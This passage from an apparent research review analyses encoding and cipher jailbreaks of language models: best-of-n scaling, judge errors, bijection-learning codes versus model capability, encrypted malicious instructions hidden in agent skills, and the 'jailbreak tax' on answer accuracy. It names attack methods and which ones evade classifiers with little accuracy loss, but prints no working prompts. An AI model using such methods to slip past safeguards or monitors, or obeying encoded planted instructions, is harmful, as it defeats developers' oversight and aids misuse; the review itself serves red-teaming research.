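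Random character changes still succeeded on 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, a newer model, within 1,000 attempts. The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of attempts. A language model trained to write jailbreak text did better than character changes on a single attempt, but fell behind by the fifteenth and reached only 75.2% after 1,000. Similarly, a two-layer stack could beat a single cipher on the first attempt but fall behind by the twentieth if its successes were concentrated on fewer requests.

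Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed power law. In tests of up to 10,000 attempts on small open models, the exponent kept rising with more attempts. Earlier researchers had reported that the curve eventually becomes exponential, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of test requests. Once nearly every request has been broken, the average depends on the hardest one left, and the chance that any single request stays unbroken falls exponentially with more attempts. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the prompt's letters, though a check with character changes gave a similar pattern. The disagreement matters most for forecasts far beyond the measured range, such as from 100 attempts to 10,000.

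### More attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong

A best-of-n count treats a request as broken if the judge marks any one answer unsafe, so a single mistake by the judge is enough. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 22% of requests that never drew a harmful answer will count as broken after 25 attempts. After several hundred attempts, nearly all of them will. Hughes and colleagues guard against this with manual review, while Huang's figures rely on GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

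Biroli checked how often automated judges wrongly flag answers as harmful by having people label 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. For one small model, people agreed with 79% of the harmful verdicts from HarmBench's classifier but only 14% of those from another judge, Granite Guardian.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found equally large differences without any jailbreak. They sent each of 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The model scored 0% when asked once. With 100 attempts, every request got at least one answer with no stock refusal phrase, so phrase matching gave a success rate of 100%. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers by StrongREJECT's criteria, and 42% by the researchers' own informal reading.

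They also translated the requests into the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues had used, and kept the best of the four answers. Across three small models, this succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by phrase matching and 2.7% when judged by the StrongREJECT criteria. Of the 50 answers they inspected from one model, 31 were only the request translated back into English.

### What a fair test of stacking has to hold fixed

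To measure the effect of depth, researchers need to give single and stacked encodings the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but gave its own attack 392 attempts per request and the rival one. In another case, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found success rates of 64% for one attack and 32% for another when the first was allowed up to 25 answers and the second only one. When both were allowed at most five, the first attack's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of answers explains only part of that reversal.

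The attempts also have to differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues discovered that they had been sending one fixed encoding 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off, so they were repeating a single attempt. They turned the randomness on and reran the whole experiment. A comparison between stacked and single encodings also needs the same number of distinct encodings on each side. Twenty transformations give 20 single codes but thousands of stacks, so an attacker who has run out of single codes can stack them just to get new attempts.

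Both arms need the same requests, and researchers should not choose requests because they resisted single encodings, as was done for the stacks of up to six ciphers. Reporting successes for each request would show whether a deeper stack works on new requests or works more often on the same ones. Both arms also need the same framing, including any story, the explanation of the code, the worked examples and whether the answer is encoded.

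Using the same judge for both arms is necessary, but its errors may still differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues write the measured rate as

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − true rate)

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. Deeper stacks produce more garbled answers, so human checks need to cover each depth separately.

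Encoded attacks can also be compared with the plain request, sent the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 160 plain requests on Llama 2 7B and reached a success rate of 83% after 50 attempts at a high temperature, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak on that model. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, which inflates both numbers. Still, if a complicated attack can't beat simple repetition, there is little reason to think it works because of its encoding.

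*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test than Huang does. It applies all 132 ordered pairs of 12 prompt rewrites to AdvBench's 520 requests and compares each pair with both of its parts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model. It also checks that both rewrites survive in the final prompt, since a second rewrite can erase the first. Most pairs did no better than the stronger of their two parts, and many did worse. A small share did better, but which ones varied by model. With so many pairs, a few will do better by chance, so those pairs would need a second test on new requests. Some of the 12 rewrites are also role-play or fictional framings instead of reversible encodings.

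## Tests that adjust the difficulty of the code to the model

A cipher that one model reads easily may be gibberish to another, so when both receive the same encoded requests, differences in their responses may reflect how well they read the cipher more than how readily they refuse. In 2024, Huang and colleagues, who proposed the overload hypothesis, addressed this problem by inventing codes whose difficulty they could adjust for each model. They concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. Their results for Claude models partly support this, but their main results for GPT models suggest the opposite. Studies of other attacks have mostly found that more capable models are somewhat harder to break, or that capability makes little consistent difference.

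### Why a fixed cipher compares models badly

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested eight models on 440 unsafe requests, in plain text and in several ciphers, and counted nonsense answers as refusals. The table gives the share of requests that five of the models answered when the requests were in plain text, in Caesar cipher and in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet.

| Model | Plain text | Caesar | Atbash |
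|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 46% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 2% | 0% |

Mistral 7B answered more than twice as many plain-text requests as GPT-4o did. Most of the models could not follow encoded requests and often replied with nonsense, so the cipher results are a poor measure of how readily they comply. GPT-4o looks like the only unsafe model of the five when requests are in Caesar cipher, and all five look perfectly safe when requests are in Atbash.

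Models can differ widely in their ability to read encoded text. *CipherBank*, which used harmless text, showed models three examples of a cipher and then tested whether they could decode a new passage exactly. On ROT13, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 83% of the time, GPT-4o 38%, GPT-4o-mini 4% and Mixtral 8x22B 0.4%.

It is also hard to find one cipher that suits two models equally well, because their strengths differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded more passages than OpenAI's o1 in ROT13 (83% to 60%) and reversed text (64% to 15%), but fewer when the cipher swapped neighboring characters (7% to 32%).

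### A new code for each attempt

A bijection is a one-to-one matching between two sets. In bijection learning, a program randomly matches the letters of the alphabet to other letters, numbers or fragments of text. The model learns this code within the conversation and then receives a harmful request written in it. The model replies in the same code, and the program translates the reply into English.

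A random code does not appear online, so no model has an advantage from having seen it in pretraining. Huang and colleagues could also adjust its difficulty by changing its dispersion, which they defined as the number of letters that do not stand for themselves. At a dispersion of 0 the text is plain English, and at 26 every letter changes. Swapping *a* with *e* and *t* with *r* gives a dispersion of 4, and "water the plants" becomes "werat rha plenrs". Giving each letter more digits makes codes that use numbers harder still.

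Dispersion is only a rough measure of difficulty because it ignores how common the letters are. The letters *e*, *t*, *a* and *o* make up more than a third of ordinary English text, while *j*, *q*, *x* and *z* make up less than 1%. A code that changes the first four is much harder to read than one that changes the last four, although both have a dispersion of 4. This variation in difficulty may partly explain why retrying with new random codes helped the attack.

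Models seem to work out such codes instead of guessing from context. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) gave six models harmless tasks in which a substitution code replaced some of the text. The models did better when the code was reversible than when it was irreversible and so could not be deciphered. The gap was small but appeared on all four datasets. Rivasseau found that newer models can also converse in codes that older ones could not.

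### From refusals to gibberish

Huang and colleagues varied dispersion on the two cheapest models in their study, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. They used 35 HarmBench requests, five from each harm category, and allowed six attempts at each request. GPT-4o-mini also labelled three kinds of failure: stock refusals, incoherent text, and unhelpful replies that usually just repeated the request and offered to help.

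At low dispersion, both models understood the code and often refused. As dispersion rose, refusals became rarer and the attack succeeded more often, with success peaking at intermediate levels. At higher levels, most replies were incoherent or unhelpful, and at the highest levels the models could not learn the code and the attack stopped working. With 35 requests, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%, so the rise and fall in success is more certain than exactly where it peaked.

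The models could no longer read the requests at the hardest levels, so the absence of refusals there is not evidence that safety training had failed. In the homoglyph study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, four small open models refused nearly everything in two encodings that none of them could read, whether it was harmful or harmless. A model's response to an unreadable code is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat the same request if it could read it.

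To measure how much the codes impaired the models, Huang and colleagues gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, in codes of varying difficulty. Accuracy fell steadily as dispersion rose and as the codes used more characters for each letter. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost all its ability on the exam when the code replaced every letter with a four- or five-digit number.

The decoding rate was not measured on the harmful requests, so MMLU accuracy served as a substitute. It is a rough one, since a wrong answer could mean that the model misread the question, reasoned less well in code or made a mistake in writing its answer.

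They then plotted attack success against MMLU accuracy for each code. From the hardest codes to easier ones, success against the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families first rose as the models' answers became more coherent, then fell as the models began refusing again. Against Gemini models, success kept rising as the codes got easier.

The Gemini result makes sense if those models' refusals were already weak for lightly altered text. If their chance of refusing barely changed with difficulty, a harder code would only add decoding errors. The overload hypothesis would have to explain why an easy-to-read code was enough to get past Gemini's refusals.

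### Do stronger models have higher peaks?

The argument that more capable models are more vulnerable rests mainly on these curves. Within a family, the more capable model had the higher peak attack success rate, and it also scored higher on MMLU in the code that produced that peak. Huang and colleagues describe the attack as getting stronger with scale and say it may become even more effective on future models.

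The more capable model scores higher on MMLU in general, so its higher MMLU score at the peak is not very surprising. Its higher success rate is more informative. If overload were the whole explanation, a stronger model might only need a harder code before its refusals weakened, which would move the peak without raising it. A higher peak means that the stronger model refused less at its peak than the weaker model did at its own, gave better answers there, or both.

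However, the curves are based on the same 35 requests, with six attempts each. Taking the highest point of each curve also favors models that happened to do unusually badly with one code, and the researchers ran their larger sweeps only on the cheaper models. Their main test is more precise because it uses all 320 HarmBench test requests and a code chosen for each model. The table compares it with 11 existing encodings, each tried once, and counts a success if any of the 11 worked.

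| Model | 11 existing encodings | Random codes | Attempts with random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.7% | 82.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 27.8% | 78.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.9% | 86.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3% | 64.1% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 59.1% | 40 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the hardest Claude model to break with existing encodings but the easiest with random codes. GPT-4o was easier to break than the other GPT model tested when the attack used existing encodings, but slightly harder when it used random codes. A ranking of models based on existing encodings can therefore be badly wrong for codes that an attacker adjusts to each model.

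The random-code results do not show a consistent effect of capability. Among the Claude models, which all had 20 attempts, the small Claude 3 Haiku was 4 points easier to break than Claude 3 Opus, the largest of its generation. That gap could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 8 points easier to break than Opus, which is less likely to be chance, but Sonnet was also a later model and its safety training may have differed. Huang and colleagues used a code that replaced letters with other letters on Haiku and a harder number code on Opus and Sonnet.

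The GPT results do not support the claim, even allowing for the unequal numbers of attempts. The attack had four more attempts against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o-mini, but its success rate was still 5 points lower. This difference could also be due to chance, but the gap was much larger on a set of 50 AdvBench requests, where the attack succeeded on 88% with GPT-4o-mini and 66% with GPT-4o. This time the attack had more attempts against GPT-4o-mini, 47 compared with 39. However, the researchers had set each limit at the point where success was tapering off, so eight more attempts against GPT-4o would probably not have closed the 22-point gap.

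A better objection is that GPT-4o may not have been tested with the codes most effective against it. Both GPT models received letter codes with the same dispersion. If stronger models are most vulnerable to harder codes, as Huang and colleagues argue, the test could have understated GPT-4o's vulnerability. GPT-4o was no easier to break than the other GPT model with codes of that difficulty, but harder codes might have succeeded more often.

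On the same AdvBench requests, the attack success rate reached 94% for Claude 3 Opus in six attempts and 92% for Haiku in 21. Haiku's rate could not have been above 92% after six attempts, so Opus was at least slightly easier to break with six attempts each. On HarmBench, the rate was higher for Haiku after 20 attempts each. The choice of requests and the number of attempts can therefore affect which of the two models appears more vulnerable.

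The grading may also have affected the comparison. GPT-4o-mini first corrected small spelling errors in the decoded answers, which could have helped models that wrote less accurately in code. People then checked every answer that an automated judge had marked unsafe, and confirmed the verdict only if the answer was practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific. This check removes many false alarms, but attacks can then have a higher success rate against a knowledgeable model than against a less knowledgeable one that refuses equally often.

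Safety training can outweigh any of these differences. Huang and colleagues also ran TAP, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request to make it more persuasive. Earlier work reported a 94% success rate with TAP on an early release of GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues got 34% on the August 2024 release, which they describe as having stronger safety tuning. The two setups may have differed, but the drop is far larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on either set of requests.

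### Scale and resistance to other attacks

Experiments with plain text require no decoding, so they show more clearly how model size alone affects resistance. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models from two families, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most tasks involved classifying text, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The attacks added a string of tokens meant to make the model give the wrong answer. The researchers counted only examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a lack of basic ability would not look like a lack of robustness.

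Among models without safety training, larger ones were not consistently more robust. On movie reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate was higher against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with about 124 million parameters. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, model size seemed to make no difference.

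*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier report on this project by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, helps explain the uneven results. Models trained from slightly different points near the end of the same pretraining run could differ considerably in robustness. These random differences could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes even of increasing it tenfold. A gap of a few points between two released models in an encoding attack may therefore be unrelated to their general ability.

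Size had a clearer effect once Howe and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a model to give the right answers to attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computing power. Models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but the gap did not widen. In the researchers' one test of chat models with ordinary safety training, larger Qwen2.5 models were better than smaller ones at resisting attacks meant to make them comply with harmful requests. The researchers think the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may also explain this result.

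Training against strings at the end of a prompt also helped larger models more than smaller ones when the strings were placed slightly earlier. When the string came at the beginning, this training did not reliably protect a model of any size. If encoded text works similarly, a larger model might extend its refusals to codes that resemble those in its safety training but still fail on very different ones. Howe and colleagues did not test encodings, so this is only an analogy.

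Howe and colleagues also found that doubling the computing power of both attacker and defender favored the attacker at every model size they studied. This advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continued.

A much larger comparison found that more capable models were harder to persuade. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to write human-like jailbreaks and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The tests covered 29 target models and 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and gave all the targets the same safety instructions.

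Success fell gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then rapidly once the target was ahead. A curve based on the target's capability explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each model. That figure excludes four early Llama models, which were much more robust than expected from their scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavier safety training was responsible. Later Llama models did not show the same extra robustness.

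This trend may not carry over to encoded requests. A persuasive attacker has to find an argument that the target does not see through, which gets harder as the target gets smarter. In bijection learning, a simple program generates the codes and can make them harder, which requires no understanding. The attack is limited by the target's ability to read the code, which improves with capability.

Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless cite the bijection study in support of their finding. They read it as showing an effect in both directions, with capable models refusing more consistently and weak ones often failing to produce anything harmful. Huang and colleagues emphasized that capable models were more severely jailbroken. The mixed results in Huang and colleagues' main table are consistent with both readings.

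Public attack competitions have found a weaker link with capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable overall, but finds little or no consistent relationship across individual models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that collected about 272,000 attempts to plant malicious instructions in material that AI agents read. Success rates on 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were among the most capable models of their time, and capability correlated only weakly with robustness.

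### Decoding more, refusing less and being more exposed

The claim that stronger models are more vulnerable to encoding attacks can mean that they decode more requests, that they refuse a smaller share of the requests they decode, or that they give more harmful answers overall. The evidence for the first is strong, despite exceptions such as o1's trouble with reversed text, but it does not establish the other two.

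The two-factor model also covers an attacker who can choose the difficulty k of the code. If p(k) and r(k) are a model's chances of decoding and of not refusing at that difficulty, its exposure to a single attempt is

exposure = the largest value of p(k) × r(k) over all k

As with stacks, a better decoder is at least as exposed as a weaker one if both refuse equally often. The better decoder is safer only if its r(k) is low enough to offset its higher p(k).

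Huang and colleagues' GPT results may be an example. If GPT-4o read the letter codes at least as well as GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4o because it refused more of the requests it understood. The low success rates of attacks on GPT-5 using requests it could decode, described earlier, are better evidence because Handa and colleagues measured decoding directly. However, they used fixed ciphers, and a code adjusted to GPT-5 might have succeeded more often.

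Models can also fail to refuse harmful requests that they understand. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested models' understanding of rewritten requests separately from their answers, and found that this could happen when the requests were written in a different script. For such requests, better decoding alone would not make a model safer.

Some of the newest models decode more and also act on a larger share of what they decode. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) hid encrypted malicious instructions in the skills that AI agents use. GPT-6 Sol fully decoded 94.2% of the instructions, and the attack succeeded in 29.5% of cases. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 61.9% and 6.5%. Dividing the success rate by the decoding rate gives about 31% for Sol and 10% for Luna, so better decoding accounts for only part of the gap.

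Adding another stage of decryption raised the attack's success rate on three of the eight models in that study and lowered it on the other five. Increasing dispersion can also help or hurt an attack, depending on the model.

These results measure a different failure from answering a user's harmful request. To resist the attack, an agent has to notice that an instruction is malicious and did not come from its user. If it does not resist, the attack still succeeds only if the agent is competent enough to carry out the instruction. GPT-6 Sol's higher rate after decoding could therefore reflect greater skill at completing the task as well as weaker resistance. Separating the two would require counting how often each model tried to follow the decoded instructions, whether or not it succeeded.

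## How useful the answers are after decoding

A model can decode a harmful request, agree to help and still give a wrong or empty answer. This loss of accuracy is called the jailbreak tax. When it is large, a complicated encoding is less dangerous than its success rate suggests. In 2026 tests on Claude models, more capable models lost less accuracy, although some elaborate ciphers still made every model much less accurate.

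### Why an unsafe answer can be worthless

Souly and colleagues had found that GPT-4's answers in Scots Gaelic were mostly vacuous. They suspected that jailbreaks generally make models less capable, especially jailbreaks that use unusual encodings. They could not test this by sending harmful requests to ordinary models, because a poor answer might be a partial refusal instead of a sign that the model lacked the ability.

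They ran two experiments to avoid this problem. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent the modified requests to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral trained not to refuse. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals in ordinary models also tended to damage the answers most.

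Counting refusals by phrase matching may explain part of this pattern, because the method treats gibberish as an answer. But the lower MMLU scores do not depend on phrase matching, so at least some of the jailbreaks did make GPT-4o less accurate.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) also found that answers to attacks using ciphers and low-resource languages were often less useful than the models' refusal rates would suggest. According to the paper, such attacks could become a greater threat once models handle the encodings better.

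### Measuring the loss

Measuring the tax on harmful requests is difficult. Only an expert can tell whether the answer to a dangerous technical question is right, and a model that refuses the plain question provides no normal answer for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They defined the tax as

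jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the model's accuracy before the researchers taught it to refuse. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. If a model gets 80% of questions right at baseline and 60% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

The questions covered biology and mathematics, and included 1,000 from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, and 1,000 school word problems from GSM8K. The researchers used two methods to make Llama 3.1 models refuse a subject. With an instruction in the system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version refused 99.6% of the school problems. When it was instead trained further on examples of refusals, it refused 95.5%.

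The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the model's own safety training. Researchers reworded school math problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking without changing the arithmetic, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. An unusual subject might itself make a problem harder, so the baseline used versions about unicorns and magic potions.

### Losses of up to 92%

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found accuracy losses ranging from almost nothing to 92%. A system-prompt instruction that cancelled an earlier instruction to refuse did not reduce the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy, so learning to refuse had not damaged its abilities. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions also lowered accuracy only slightly. The most damaging attack was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target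 answers. It reduced the same model's accuracy on school problems by as much as 91%.

None of the eight attacks used a cipher, so these very large losses are not evidence about ciphers. The closest attack was translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, translation reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 40%, which implies a drop from 44.5% to below 27%.

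How often an attack got a model to answer was a poor predictor of how good the answers were. PAIR and a related attack got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly worked out that one worker earned 20 kilograms more cargo than another. When the problem was reworded to make the cargo contraband, a jailbreak got the model to answer, but it made a mistake about the worker's raises and answered 7.

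The jailbreak tax was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as for the 8-billion and 70-billion versions. It also did not rise steadily with problem difficulty. For example, the tax from PAIR was higher on school problems than on competition problems.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on newer models

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They used two attacks that split the question into pieces and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's ability to answer the questions. Cunningham and colleagues took the difference between the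 two results as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Zhu and colleagues tested this much more broadly in May 2026. Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role-play and planted instructions. Most of the 28 came from people who had tried to break deployed safeguards, including entrants in Anthropic's bug bounty program. The researchers applied the jailbreaks to harmless questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology, and calculated each model's relative loss of accuracy.

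The study tested five Claude models and ran the strongest, Opus 4.6, both normally and with maximum thinking. The table shows accuracy on plain questions, followed by average accuracy under the jailbreaks. The WMDP results cover only its biology questions, and CloningScenarios consists of questions about multi-step laboratory procedures. The last column shows the relative loss in accuracy, averaged over all five benchmarks.

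| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP | CloningScenarios | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% |
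| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

The average loss fell with each step up in capability, from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Most of that 7.7% comes from CloningScenarios, where Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Its average loss on the other four benchmarks was 3.5%.

CloningScenarios is an exception to the trend, since Opus 4.6's relative loss grew with maximum thinking. This is not reassuring, because its jailbroken accuracy still rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, and the loss grew only because accuracy on plain questions rose even more. The result is also imprecise, as the plain scores are all consistent with a test of only 33 questions, where each question is worth 3 percentage points.

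### Why ciphers cost more than other jailbreaks

Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but the loss was much smaller for Sonnet 4 and stayed low for the stronger models. Losses from complex ciphers fell more gradually. The stronger models lost little accuracy on leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code, but a few elaborate ciphers remained difficult for all of them.

Much of the difference between models seems to come from how well they decode. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond and found that successful decoding correlated strongly with precision on the task (r = 0.793). This is consistent with the earlier finding that harder invented codes lowered MMLU scores.

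A simple calculation shows how decoding errors alone could produce a tax. Suppose a model answers a share A of plain questions correctly and decodes a share p of encoded ones. It does as well as usual on the questions it decodes, and guesses on the rest with a chance g of being right. Its relative loss is then

loss = (1 − p) × (1 − g/A)

Suppose models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly when they can read them. A model that decodes half the questions then loses 34% of its accuracy, while one that decodes 95% loses about 3%. A model that decodes nothing loses only 69%, because it still guesses some answers correctly. Relative losses on multiple-choice tests can therefore understate how badly a cipher disrupts a weak model.

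The number of input tokens a jailbreak added was also a good predictor of the loss in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across all the jailbreaks and 0.59 among ciphers alone. The loss was not significantly related to how predictable the text was to a model, so length seems to matter more than unfamiliarity. This result concerns only accuracy, so unfamiliar text could still weaken refusals.

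Each stacked layer of Base64 makes text about a third longer, so 300 characters become 400 after one layer, 536 after two and 716 after three. Other transformations, such as reversal, add no characters. Some of the 28 jailbreaks combined several methods, but the study did not vary the number of layers separately, so it does not show how much each extra layer reduces accuracy.

### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

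The loss also depends on how much reasoning the question requires. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needed by comparing plain-text accuracy with and without a prompt to reason first. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 on WMDP, which mostly tests recall. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP.

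Losses followed this ordering closely for Sonnet 4.5 and both Opus models, but not for Haiku 4.5, which did badly on all five benchmarks. Haiku often failed to decode the question, so the amount of reasoning required mattered less. The evidence that encoding impairs reasoning itself is weak, because there are only five benchmarks and they also differ in subject and length.

Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shiyuan Guo, Henry Sleight and Fabien Roger, who found that models could translate a cipher accurately yet struggled to reason while writing in it. A model could therefore decode a question perfectly and still answer it less well when it has to reason in the cipher. The decoding formula above doesn't account for this because it assumes full accuracy once the model has read the question.

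Small losses could also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 67% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes the task only 36% of the time, so a relative loss of 3% per step becomes a relative loss of 46% overall.

Losses were larger in a preliminary test on biology research tasks. The test used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, running as an agent that could search the web and hand work to other agents. It averaged 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine of the jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, it lost an average of 40.0% of that score, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the single-question benchmarks.

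This figure combines very different results. The loss was only 1.7% for ROT13 and 60.7% for Morse code. The largest loss, 75.6%, came from a jailbreak that did not use a cipher. Each condition had only 30 tasks.

The agents also failed to keep using the cipher. By default, they decoded the instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain text, which a monitor could read. When the researchers told them to stay in cipher, they did so in 27.5% to 76.5% of turns, depending on the cipher. An agent that used the cipher throughout might lose more than 40%, while one working under a jailbreak designed for agents might lose less. The test therefore suggests that long tasks are more fragile, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the loss.

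### Why the two main studies disagree about capability

Nikolić and colleagues found that more capable models lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as less capable ones, while Zhu and colleagues found that they lost much less. The results may differ because the two studies tested different ranges of models. The largest Llama model in Nikolić's earlier study scored 82.8% on WMDP in plain text, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in Zhu's. The comparison is rough because the question sets and prompts were not identical, but it suggests that the most capable models in the earlier study were about as capable as the weakest in the later one.

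The attacks also differed in whether they preserved the question. A ciphered question still contains all the original information, so a better decoder can recover it. Translation and rewriting can lose details that no model can recover, such as a price in an arithmetic problem. Nikolić and colleagues recognized this risk and also ran a version of PAIR that was instructed not to change the question. Lost information could help explain why larger models did no better under attacks that rewrite the request, though the study did not measure how much was lost.

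The tax therefore depends on both the attack and the model. In the earlier study, some attacks on one model didn't reduce its accuracy at all, while others eliminated nearly all of it. The two attacks on Opus 4 also differed, but by less. In the later study, the same cipher could be too hard for Haiku 4.5 but lower Opus 4.5's performance much less. A loss measured on one model is a poor guide to the loss from the same attack on a stronger model.

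### What the accuracy scores leave out

The evidence that the tax falls with capability comes from one developer's models. Zhu and colleagues expect the same trend in other families, but they did not test any. Their benchmarks also substitute harmless questions for harmful requests. Answering a real harmful request may require knowledge or judgement that these questions do not test, and safety training could make the model's answer less complete.

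Multiple-choice questions also make the attacker's job look easier than it is. The researchers encoded the question but left the answer options in plain text, so a model that decoded only part of the question could use the options to work out what it was about. A real request would come without options, and the model would have to write a full answer instead of choosing a letter.

The reported accuracy for each jailbreak is also the highest from ten prompting strategies. The researchers chose the best strategy for each combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark, because no single strategy was best more than 20.2% of the time and they wanted to avoid understating what a determined attacker could get. They used the correct answers to choose, whereas an attacker would have to choose without them or practice on other questions first. They did the same for plain questions, so the selection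 raised both accuracies and did not necessarily make the loss look smaller.

Refusals could have had the opposite effect, making the loss of accuracy that Zhu and colleagues reported larger than the loss among answered questions. They divided correct answers by all the questions, so if a model refused a harmless question because its format looked suspicious, that counted as lost accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues left refused questions out when they calculated jailbroken accuracy.

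### Can complexity protect by spoiling the answer?

Complexity limited the damage when models could barely read encoded text. It still limits some attacks, since certain elaborate ciphers that often got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers also reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. An attacker forced to use one of those ciphers would get noticeably worse answers, and probably even worse ones on a long task.

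But attackers can choose methods that reduce accuracy less. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that places optimized text in front of a readable question, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of this attack that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy more. Better filters may therefore push attackers toward more elaborate methods without making the answers worse.

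A strong model can lose a large share of its performance to a jailbreak and still be more useful than a weaker model working normally. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on average under the jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain questions. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making the answers worse when arguing that their strongest models are safe, unless they have tested the particular model, attack and task.

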